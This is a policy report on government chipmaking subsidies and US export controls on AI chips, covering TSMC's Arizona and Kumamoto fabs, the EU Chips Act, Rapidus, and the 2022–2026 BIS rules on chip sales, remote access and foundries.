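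Such a country keeps its factories and engineers, however, and some knowledge will still reach it through channels the National Research Council mentions, such as published research and industrial espionage. China in 2022 also had far more experience and a much larger home market than Taiwan had in 1976. The histories therefore suggest that isolation slows progress and makes it more expensive, but they do not show that it prevents catching up.

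These cases also show that a latecomer may need only one willing supplier. RCA did not have the most advanced technology when it trained Taiwan's engineers, and American companies helped South Korea when Japanese companies would not. A government that wants to cut off a rival therefore needs the cooperation of every country with a capable supplier. Cutting off access is easier for EUV machines, which only ASML makes, than it was for memory technology in the 1980s.

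## Results of current subsidy programmes outside China

Since 2020, governments have again been spending heavily on chipmaking. It is too early to know whether these programmes will create lasting industries, but several of the factories they support now have production dates and financial accounts that can be compared with the original promises.

### How much governments spend

Goldberg and colleagues searched an international database of trade policies and found 58 chip policies that 17 countries adopted between 2010 and 2022. China spent by far the most in dollars. Relative to the size of its economy, South Korea spent more, at $51 for every $1,000 of GDP compared with China's $42. (Both figures divide thirteen years of spending by one average year's GDP, so they are useful only for comparing countries.)

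The figures for South Korea and China are both unreliable. Most of South Korea's total comes from one entry, the $72 billion Korean New Deal of 2021, which was a broad recovery programme. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to isolate the part of such packages meant for chips. Without this entry, South Korea's figure would fall below $5. China's figure depends on a market research firm's estimate of provincial spending, which may count the national Big Fund a second time. If only the Big Fund were counted, China's figure would be about $4.

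Other totals look very different. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* reports figures from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's lobby. In billions of dollars:

| | Goldberg and colleagues, 2010–22 | BCG and SIA, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 500 | 142 |
| South Korea | about 77 | 55 |
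| United States | 39 | 39 |
| India | 19 | – |
| Japan | 15 | 17.5 |
| Europe | at least 9 | 47 |
| Taiwan | none found | 16 |

(In the first column, the figures for China and South Korea follow from the GDP ratios, and those for India, Japan and Europe add up the major policies that the study lists.)

Such differences arise partly because researchers count loans and state investment differently. Goldberg and colleagues count the full amount a government announces, because the government cannot spend that money on anything else. The OECD tries to estimate only the benefit to the company. A $5 billion loan at two percentage points below the market rate would count as $5 billion by the first method and $100 million a year by the second.

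Tax breaks cause another discrepancy. Goldberg and colleagues record only new policies, so they list none for Taiwan, although the OECD found that Taiwan gives its chip companies major support. The American total of $39 billion is the CHIPS Act's budget for manufacturing grants. It leaves out the Act's investment tax credit, which is uncapped and which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025.

State shareholdings are the hardest form of support to value. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* found that 21 large chip companies received over $50 billion in support between 2014 and 2018, with cheap loans and equity concentrated in one jurisdiction. It treated state equity as subsidised in any year when the company earned less than investors would normally require. Goldberg and colleagues object that a new fab can lose money for years and still be a good investment. The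 OECD's newer database leaves out equity for now, so it probably understates China's support.

Even excluding equity, that database shows subsidies of nearly 10% of revenue for chip companies based in China in 2021 and 2022, compared with a worldwide average of just over 2% between 2005 and 2024. China's subsidies are unusually large relative to its chip companies' sales but not relative to its GDP, because those companies are small for such a large economy. The ratio to sales better indicates how much subsidies distort competition, but it also changes with the market. In 2024, chip companies received more subsidies than the year before, but the ratio fell slightly because their sales grew by 30%.

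The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that support has risen considerably relative to revenue in most regions since at least 2020. The support totals do not show how much of the money went to AI chips.

### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix in 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. By November 2024, when the US government finalised its support, the plan had grown to three fabs costing $65 billion. The government promised up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. A 25% tax credit would be worth about $16 billion if all the spending qualified, so it probably matters more than the grant.

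The three fabs are at very different stages:

| Fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | 2028 at the earliest |

In January 2024, TSMC postponed the second fab, potentially until 2028 (Fortune, 2024). It has since finished the building and brought the date forward because of strong customer demand, according to 聯合新聞網's *晶圓一哥財報揭密／台積美國廠轉盈 亞利桑那子公司獲利逾161億元*. The third fab's 2028 date, reported in 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, is also earlier than the previous target.

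Announced investment has grown much faster than the number of working factories. TSMC's Arizona campus has only one fab producing chips so far, but the company raised its planned investment there to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026, for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. At a groundbreaking for the campus's fifth phase on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was there "to announce another $100 billion", and President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then told AFP, which had reported Wei's speech in *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment*, that the total was still $265 billion. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* adds that TSMC has no timeline for spending even that amount.

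Arizona also gets new processes later than Taiwan. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and 2 nm chips at the end of 2025. If its plans hold, Arizona will start making 3 nm chips almost five years after Taiwan did, and 2 nm chips two to three years after. TSMC expects to start volume production of its next generation, A14, in 2028, about when the third Arizona fab opens.

The first fab seems to work well. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, then the head of TSMC's American business, said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The figure comes from the company and covers trial production, but it suggests that TSMC can transfer a mature process to Arizona without losing much yield. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost 5% to 20% more than the same chips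 from Taiwan, and Zhuo and Tiew's estimate of 9% for an older plant is within that range. Taiwan's economic planning chief inspected the site in 2026 and reported problems with water, electricity rules, visas and labour, according to ANI's *TSMC Arizona Project Yields Profit Amid Water and Labour Challenges*.

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary has become profitable despite higher costs. It lost more than NT$39 billion between 2021 and 2024, then earned NT$16.1 billion (about $514 million) in 2025, its first full year of production. It earned NT$18.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto unit fab swings to profit in Q1*. Results vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Taiwan News reported a profit of NT$41 million for the third quarter of 2025, down 99% from the previous quarter.

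It is hard to tell how much of the profit at TSMC's Arizona plant comes from subsidies. TSMC received NT$76.3 billion in 2025 from the American, Japanese, German and Chinese governments, but it does not publish the amount from each (洪, *前年認虧142億》台積電美國廠驚喜 去年大賺161億*). In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's grants from the United States, Japan and Germany fell by almost 99% from a year earlier, to NT$505 million, yet the Arizona plant's profit rose, so it did not depend on new grants in that quarter. But earlier grants helped pay for the plant's buildings and machines, which keeps its costs down for years.

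The accounts of TSMC's Arizona subsidiary are also a poor guide to the cost of production there. The subsidiary made a profit of almost NT$19 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half of its revenue of just over NT$40 billion, according to 何 (2026), in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*. Yet TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its overseas fabs had lowered its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was 67.7%. In a transcript from AllMind, TSMC's finance chief forecasts a reduction of 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 later.

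If the overseas fabs brought in 5% of TSMC's revenue, their gross margin would have to be roughly 30%, about 40 points below that of the other plants, to lower the company's gross margin by two points. Arizona could hardly report a profit of nearly half its revenue with a gross margin that low. Other overseas plants may account for part of the discrepancy. Arizona's profit may also reflect the prices TSMC sets for transactions between its own companies.

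### Subsidies, tariffs or AI demand

Explanations for TSMC's expansion differ. Trump credited his tariffs in his speech on 4 December, although The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* notes that the project began with support from the Biden administration. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the July increase to the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC cites demand from American customers.

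Trump threatened larger tariffs on imported chips than he imposed. In March 2025, when TSMC added its first $100 billion, he was talking about a tariff of 25% or more, according to Engadget's *TSMC is investing an additional $100 billion into semiconductor manufacturing*. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was 25%, but it covered only a narrow group of advanced AI chips and exempted those for American data centres. The government used it mainly to collect its 25% charge on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Because of the exemptions, the tariff gives American buyers of AI chips little reason to order from a domestic factory.

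The deal with Taiwan created a more direct incentive. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, a company that builds an American fab may import chips free of any future national security tariffs, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. For example, a company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The exemption rewards building in America, but it also lets some competing imports escape the tariff, which weakens the effect that made tariffs so profitable for TSMC in Zhuo and Tiew's simulation.

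Demand was probably the main reason for the scale of TSMC's expansion. The company plans to open 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad, according to 周. It is also changing its second Japanese fab from 6 nm to 3 nm because of AI demand, although American tariffs give it no reason to do so. Production costs more in Arizona, so policy and customers' wish for a supplier outside Taiwan probably explain most of the decision to build there, but the record does not show how much each contributed.

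Local subsidies can also affect where a plant is built without increasing national production. TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). TSMC has a strong incentive to say this while negotiating over tax. If it is true, Texas may only be paying to attract a plant that would otherwise go to Arizona.

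A TSMC fab in Arizona gives the United States chipmaking capacity but not the ability to develop the next manufacturing process. American engineers learn to run the production line, and some will later work for other companies or start their own. But TSMC does most of its process development in Taiwan, and its owners decide what to build next.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel is the only American company that still develops leading-edge logic processes, so supporting Intel also pays for know-how that the company controls. Its CHIPS Act award was originally a grant, payable as Intel reached construction milestones. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted the unpaid $5.7 billion, together with $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, into a stake of about 10%. It paid $20.47 a share and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

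Unlike an ordinary grant, the new agreement lets taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise. But it also removed the milestones and cancelled the government's right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in the resulting profits. Ravikumar and colleagues' best policy would require keeping to the original schedule, but the government rewrote the agreement within a year, when Intel was short of money. As a shareholder, the government also has a financial reason to help again if Intel gets into trouble.

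Intel's new fab in Arizona started production on 18A, the company's most advanced process, in 2025. Intel had planned to open its first Ohio fab in the same year, but in February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031. It later said it would add capacity only when customers had committed to buying the output. The same award covered both sites, so the subsidy alone cannot explain why one went ahead and the other was delayed.

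Samsung also had too few customers for its fab in Taylor, Texas, and work there slowed until the carmaker Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips in July 2025. Samsung had earlier scaled back its plans for the site, and the government had cut its proposed grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion. Grants lower the cost of a factory but do not guarantee orders, and a foundry without orders has little opportunity to improve its yields.

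### Packaging and memory in the United States

TSMC's advanced packaging is concentrated in Taiwan, so the company sends some of the AI chips it makes in Arizona there to be packaged. For now, the Arizona plant therefore provides less protection against a crisis in Taiwan for these chips than for products that need simpler packaging.

TSMC has begun work on its first packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a $7 billion plant nearby that is due to start production in 2028. Both projects started years after the first fab, so advanced logic chips made in the United States will have depended on Taiwan for part of their packaging for at least three years.

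High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is further behind. SK Hynix has an award of up to $458 million for a plant in Indiana that is due to assemble HBM from 2028, but the memory chips will come from South Korea. Micron has awards of more than $6 billion for memory fabs in Idaho, New York and Virginia, and plans to bring HBM packaging to the United States. If it succeeds, it will be the first company to make HBM in the United States from start to finish.

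### The European Union's 20% target

The European Chips Act took effect in September 2023 and aims to raise the EU's share of world chip production, by value, from about 10% to 20% by 2030. Since the European Commission also expected the world market to double, the EU would have to roughly quadruple the value of its chip production in seven years to meet the target.

In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target of a 20% share of the global chip market by 2030. It cited a Commission forecast that the share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The Commission was responsible for 5% of the €86 billion that the European Chips Act was expected to mobilise. National governments and companies were to provide the rest, which the Commission had no power to coordinate. By comparison, the world's largest chipmakers had budgeted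 €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023.

The EU also relied heavily on a few large projects. Intel's plan for two fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, was the most important, and Germany had promised it almost €10 billion in subsidies. Intel cancelled the plan in July 2025 because of its own financial problems. Germany had hardly spent any of the money, so the main loss was time.

The main surviving project is in Dresden, where TSMC owns 70% of a joint venture with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. Germany is paying €5 billion, about half the cost. The plant, still under construction, will make 12–28 nm chips, mainly for cars and industry. These chips are important to European manufacturers, but the plant will not be able to make competitive AI processors. The EU also has no HBM producer. Even if the EU reached its target of 20% of global chip production, it could still depend entirely on imports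 for AI chips. In September 2025 the Commission began consulting on a successor law, often called Chips Act 2.0. EU auditors had urged the Commission to check whether its targets were realistic before setting new ones.

### Japan's two strategies

Japan has paid TSMC to bring a proven manufacturing process to Kumamoto and is financing a new Japanese company, Rapidus, to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido.

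The Kumamoto fab kept to its schedule. Construction began in April 2022 and volume production at the end of 2024, at about the same time as in Arizona, where construction had started a year earlier. The Japanese government promised up to 476 billion yen, about 40% of the cost. TSMC's accounts allow a comparison of three plants that belong to the same company but receive support from different governments (profits and losses in billions of Taiwan dollars):

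| Site | Process | Volume production | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | +16.1 | +18.8 |
| Kumamoto | 12–28 nm | Since late 2024 | −9.8 | +1.0 |
| Dresden | 12–28 nm | Under construction | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The Kumamoto plant received at least as much support relative to its cost as the Phoenix plant and was built faster, but it lost money in 2025 while Phoenix made a profit. This is most likely because Phoenix sells to companies that cannot get enough advanced chips, while Kumamoto sells to carmakers and industrial firms, whose demand was weak. Phoenix's early profits are therefore weak evidence that American subsidies were better designed than Japanese ones.

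TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto, Japan, were not originally meant to make AI chips. The company has since changed its plan for the second fab, which could give Japan 3 nm production, though TSMC would control it.

Rapidus is a more ambitious project. It started in 2022 and uses a 2 nm process developed with IBM, which no longer runs large chip factories itself. By late 2025 the Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, far more than private investors had. Rapidus showed its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and planned mass production for 2027.

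A working transistor does not show that Rapidus can run a profitable factory. Before Rapidus, the most advanced logic process at a Japanese company was about 40 nm, so Japan is trying to skip many generations at once, which the foundries in Miao's data rarely did. Rapidus will lack the experience with earlier nodes that TSMC brings to its 2 nm plants. But it can buy EUV machines and hire foreign engineers, so it has a much better chance than a company under export controls. Its yields and customer orders will show whether it has succeeded. If it does, Japan will have manufacturing know-how of its own, which the Kumamoto plant alone cannot provide.

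### South Korea and India

South Korea supports its chipmakers mainly with tax credits. It raised the rate for large companies' investment in plants from 15% to 20% in 2025, and in 2024 it announced a support package of 26 trillion won (about $19 billion), most of it in loans. This is the only programme outside China and the United States whose domestic companies already have a central place in AI hardware, because SK Hynix and Samsung lead in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But both companies were leaders in memory long before the current measures, so their success is little evidence of what the recent tax credits achieved.

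Logic chips are a better test because the government wants to change South Korea's position in that market. It aims to raise the country's share of world production from 3% to 10% by 2030, according to the think tank CEPA. Samsung's falling share of the foundry market suggests that the plan is not going well. Samsung has the machines, the capital and decades of experience in memory, so a lack of subsidy is unlikely to be the reason.

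Goldberg and colleagues found that India was the only country without an established chip industry trying to enter with large-scale state support. It ranks fourth in their spending totals. They count $17.5 billion under its main programme, from 2021, but $7.5 billion of that comes from related schemes, some for other electronics. A smaller Indian scheme in 2012 did not produce a commercial fab.

The Indian government now pays half the cost of approved fabs, and state governments add more. India still took time to attract a capable partner. A planned venture between the Indian mining group Vedanta and Foxconn collapsed in 2023 before it had secured a manufacturing process. In 2024 the government approved a fab in Gujarat by the Indian company Tata, which will use technology from Taiwan's Powerchip to make chips at 28 nm and older nodes. Micron is also setting up a plant in Gujarat to assemble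 and test memory chips, with public money covering 70% of the cost.

Like Taiwan's first chip projects in the 1970s, these projects rely on a foreign licence and an older process to make simple products. They could eventually train enough engineers for more advanced chipmaking, but they will not supply AI processors for many years. Until then, Indian developers will have to use chips made elsewhere.

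## The export rules that decide who may buy or rent AI chips

Most countries get their AI chips from abroad, and US export law limits what they can get even when the chips never enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. It reviews some licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it will probably refuse them, and decides others case by case.

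### How a chip comes under US control

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, which gives the same TPP.

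A chip comes under the strictest controls if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could avoid these controls by splitting a powerful processor into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. Slightly weaker chips face lighter requirements. The controls also cover servers that contain controlled chips.

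The rules also depend on the chips' destination, and are strictest for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. There are 22 of these, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Exports to a larger group of countries also need licences because BIS worries that chips sent there could end up in China.

The location of the buyer's headquarters can matter more than the chip's destination. A chip bound for Germany needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. This prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

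Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad, for example in Taiwan or South Korea, needs the same US licence as an American one if its production relied on certain US technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip depends on American design software or equipment, so the rule covers nearly all of them, whoever designed them. A controlled chip also stays under US law after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). The United States can enforce these controls against TSMC because TSMC could not operate without American suppliers, but it has less power over SMIC, which it has already cut off from many of those suppliers.

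### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

BIS introduced the controls on AI chips in October 2022, together with restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Until then the United States had aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, saying that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

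The first version of the export rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, which it could sell to China without a licence. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it.

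In October 2023 BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with the density test. It also introduced the headquarters test and, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a large amount of fast memory and a TPP of about 2,400, low enough to avoid the new limits. This combination made it much better at running models than at training them. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again that summer.

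The December 2024 rules restricted the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, so they also affected chips that Chinese companies designed and made themselves. At the same time, BIS tightened its equipment controls and added 140 companies to its Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company any goods that are subject to US export law.

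The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further by requiring licences worldwide. It put countries into three tiers: the United States' closest allies could buy almost freely, countries under an arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and most others had a quota. The quota was 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies had ways to exceed it. The American chip lobby, SIA (2025), objected that the rule covered many mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

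In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial on sales to China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X is just within both limits. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip that Nvidia designed to fit the limits would not qualify.

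Sales of each product to China may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, assumes that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. China could then buy up to 850,000 H200s (0.5 × 0.85 × 2 million). The limit will hardly grow, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. The limit has mattered little so far because the Chinese government has refused H200 imports.

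The US government takes its share of these chip sales to China through the 25% tariff of January 2026. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips when they enter the country. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, where an American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States, and incur the tariff, before it can go to China.

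The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes the permitted chips as 13 times as powerful as those allowed before. This seems to compare the new TPP limit of 21,000 with the old limit of 1,600. The H200's TPP is less than seven times the H20's. CFR also argues that the rule would block most or all exports if BIS applied it strictly. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need, which is difficult while advanced chips are scarce.

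The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test to another part of the regulations, so after the decision not to enforce the rule, exporters asked whether the test still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States and dated from November 2023. A Chinese company therefore had some chance of getting a licence to buy H200s for use in China, but faced a presumption of denial if the chips were for its own data centre in Malaysia.

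### The rule in force since November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres owned by others. A BIS rule to restrict this "remote access" took effect on 19 November 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that chips rented abroad account for about a fifth of China's AI compute.

A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the limit is about 760 chips, close to the 750 given in most reports. The limit is the same for the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but is more useful because its memory is faster. For the B200, the limit is about 330 chips.

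This is a small amount of compute, since leading developers train models on clusters more than a hundred times as large. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice this amount without a licence, as a low-volume order.

BIS adds up the compute that all restricted companies receive at one data centre, or across several data centres that share work as a single system. A company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would help little with training a large model, which needs chips that constantly exchange data, but it could be enough to run finished models for customers.

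The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier may need a licence if the data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Suppliers must therefore ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

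BIS makes an exception for compute used only in commercial recommender systems, which select products or content for users. A Chinese social media company may rent a large number of chips to choose which videos to show if the supplier reports this to BIS. The company may not use those chips to generate videos or text.

Data centres that already provided restricted companies with this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't obtain one face "future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

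A separate requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Any controlled chip sent to or within these countries now needs a licence, whatever its use. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the chips and everyone involved in the sale. The exemption does not extend to the remote access requirement:

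| | Remote access | Five added countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What requires a licence | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies | Any controlled AI chip |
| American-owned data centres | Covered | Exempt, with monthly reports |
| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case | Case by case |

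An American cloud company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence unless it plans to rent more than 760 H100s there to Chinese customers. According to ChinaTalk, the rule does not currently apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia.

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its country tiers and its controls on AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips and the older licence requirement for the wider group of countries. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, under which preapproved companies need no licence. BIS had not amended the new rule by early December 2026 and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

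### Controls on what foundries may make

Besides buying or renting finished chips, a Chinese company can obtain compute by designing a chip and having a foreign foundry make it. IFP reports that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies, in breach of US controls.

In January 2025 BIS responded with its foundry due diligence rule, which presumes that any logic chip made on an advanced process is a controlled AI chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer. The foundry or packaging company can rebut this presumption, for example by certifying that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. BIS put the burden of proof on the companies that make the chips because a shell company's description of its own design was weak evidence.

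The November 2026 rule removes these ways of certifying a chip for designers in China, in the other countries that already needed licences, and in the five newly added countries. It also requires a licence to ship a controlled chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The rule also affects some countries friendly to the United States. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

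### Whether BIS can regulate renting

The law behind these rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets BIS regulate goods, software and technology when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Renting out computing power moves none of these to the customer, so for years BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity.

BIS now relies on its power over how buyers use controlled goods. If a Malaysian company bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the rental as a transfer from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly allows this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill 369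 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, but it has not become law.

BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating new shipments than for regulating chips already abroad. The law plainly covers exports, and BIS has long restricted them according to how the buyer will use the goods. Even if courts limited its power over installed chips, BIS could still refuse to license new ones for a data centre that ignored the rule. Most operators will want newer chips, so this threat may be enough to make them comply.

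A second dispute is over whether BIS's 2023 rule already restricted rented compute. BIS argues that the rule, which bars supplying chips "for" a Chinese company, covered data centres where such a company used more than half of the compute, and that companies that broke it should report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises this as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 text did not mention rented compute and the industry had believed that renting was legal.

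The old and new tests can give opposite results. A data centre that rents 2,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company would pass BIS's version of the 2023 test but exceeds the new threshold of 12 million TPP. One that rents 300 of its 500 H100s to a Chinese company is well below the new threshold, but in BIS's view it has needed a licence since 2023.

### Dutch and Japanese machines, Chinese minerals

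The United States imposed the October 2022 controls alone, as Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* notes, but Chinese chipmakers could also buy equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, and a year later it added two older models. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin layers and etching patterns.

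Dutch and Japanese export rules do not exactly match the American ones. If a Chinese foundry can buy a Japanese substitute for a banned American machine, the American equipment maker loses the sale with no gain in security. Bills in the US Senate would force the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Both governments have a reason to resist, since their companies earn a lot from sales to China.

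China has its own export controls, which rely on its dominance in minerals. It produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing materials. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and banned their export to the United States in December 2024, a day after BIS announced its HBM controls. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for seven rare earths.

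In October 2025 China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. China would have reviewed uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. As part of a trade truce, it then suspended these rules and the ban on gallium and germanium until November 2026. After the remote access rule came out that month, China's foreign ministry said it would take "necessary measures".

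These controls threaten AI chips less directly than American controls do. The processors are mostly silicon, and a chip plant needs only small quantities of rare earths. Chipmaking machines do contain rare-earth magnets, but carmakers and arms manufacturers use far more of them. China can therefore pressure the US government by hurting other industries, and the truce suggests that this works.

### How much gets through

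Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 study, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases document much smaller amounts. In December 2025, for example, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which would be several thousand chips. The cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found, and the estimates rely on incomplete evidence such as reports from sellers.

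Smuggling almost certainly continues. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed it does, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading Chinese models. Chinese companies cannot legally buy these chips, but they could have rented them, so the finding does not prove smuggling.

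The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. BIS added it and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. This figure covers the affiliates' imports, whether or not the hardware later reached China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS acted because of a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred.

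Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. BIS left out a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues, however, that the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips. On that view, the listing matters for advanced chips because Megaspeed's license applications now face a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review, though weaker chips made abroad may still escape the restrictions.

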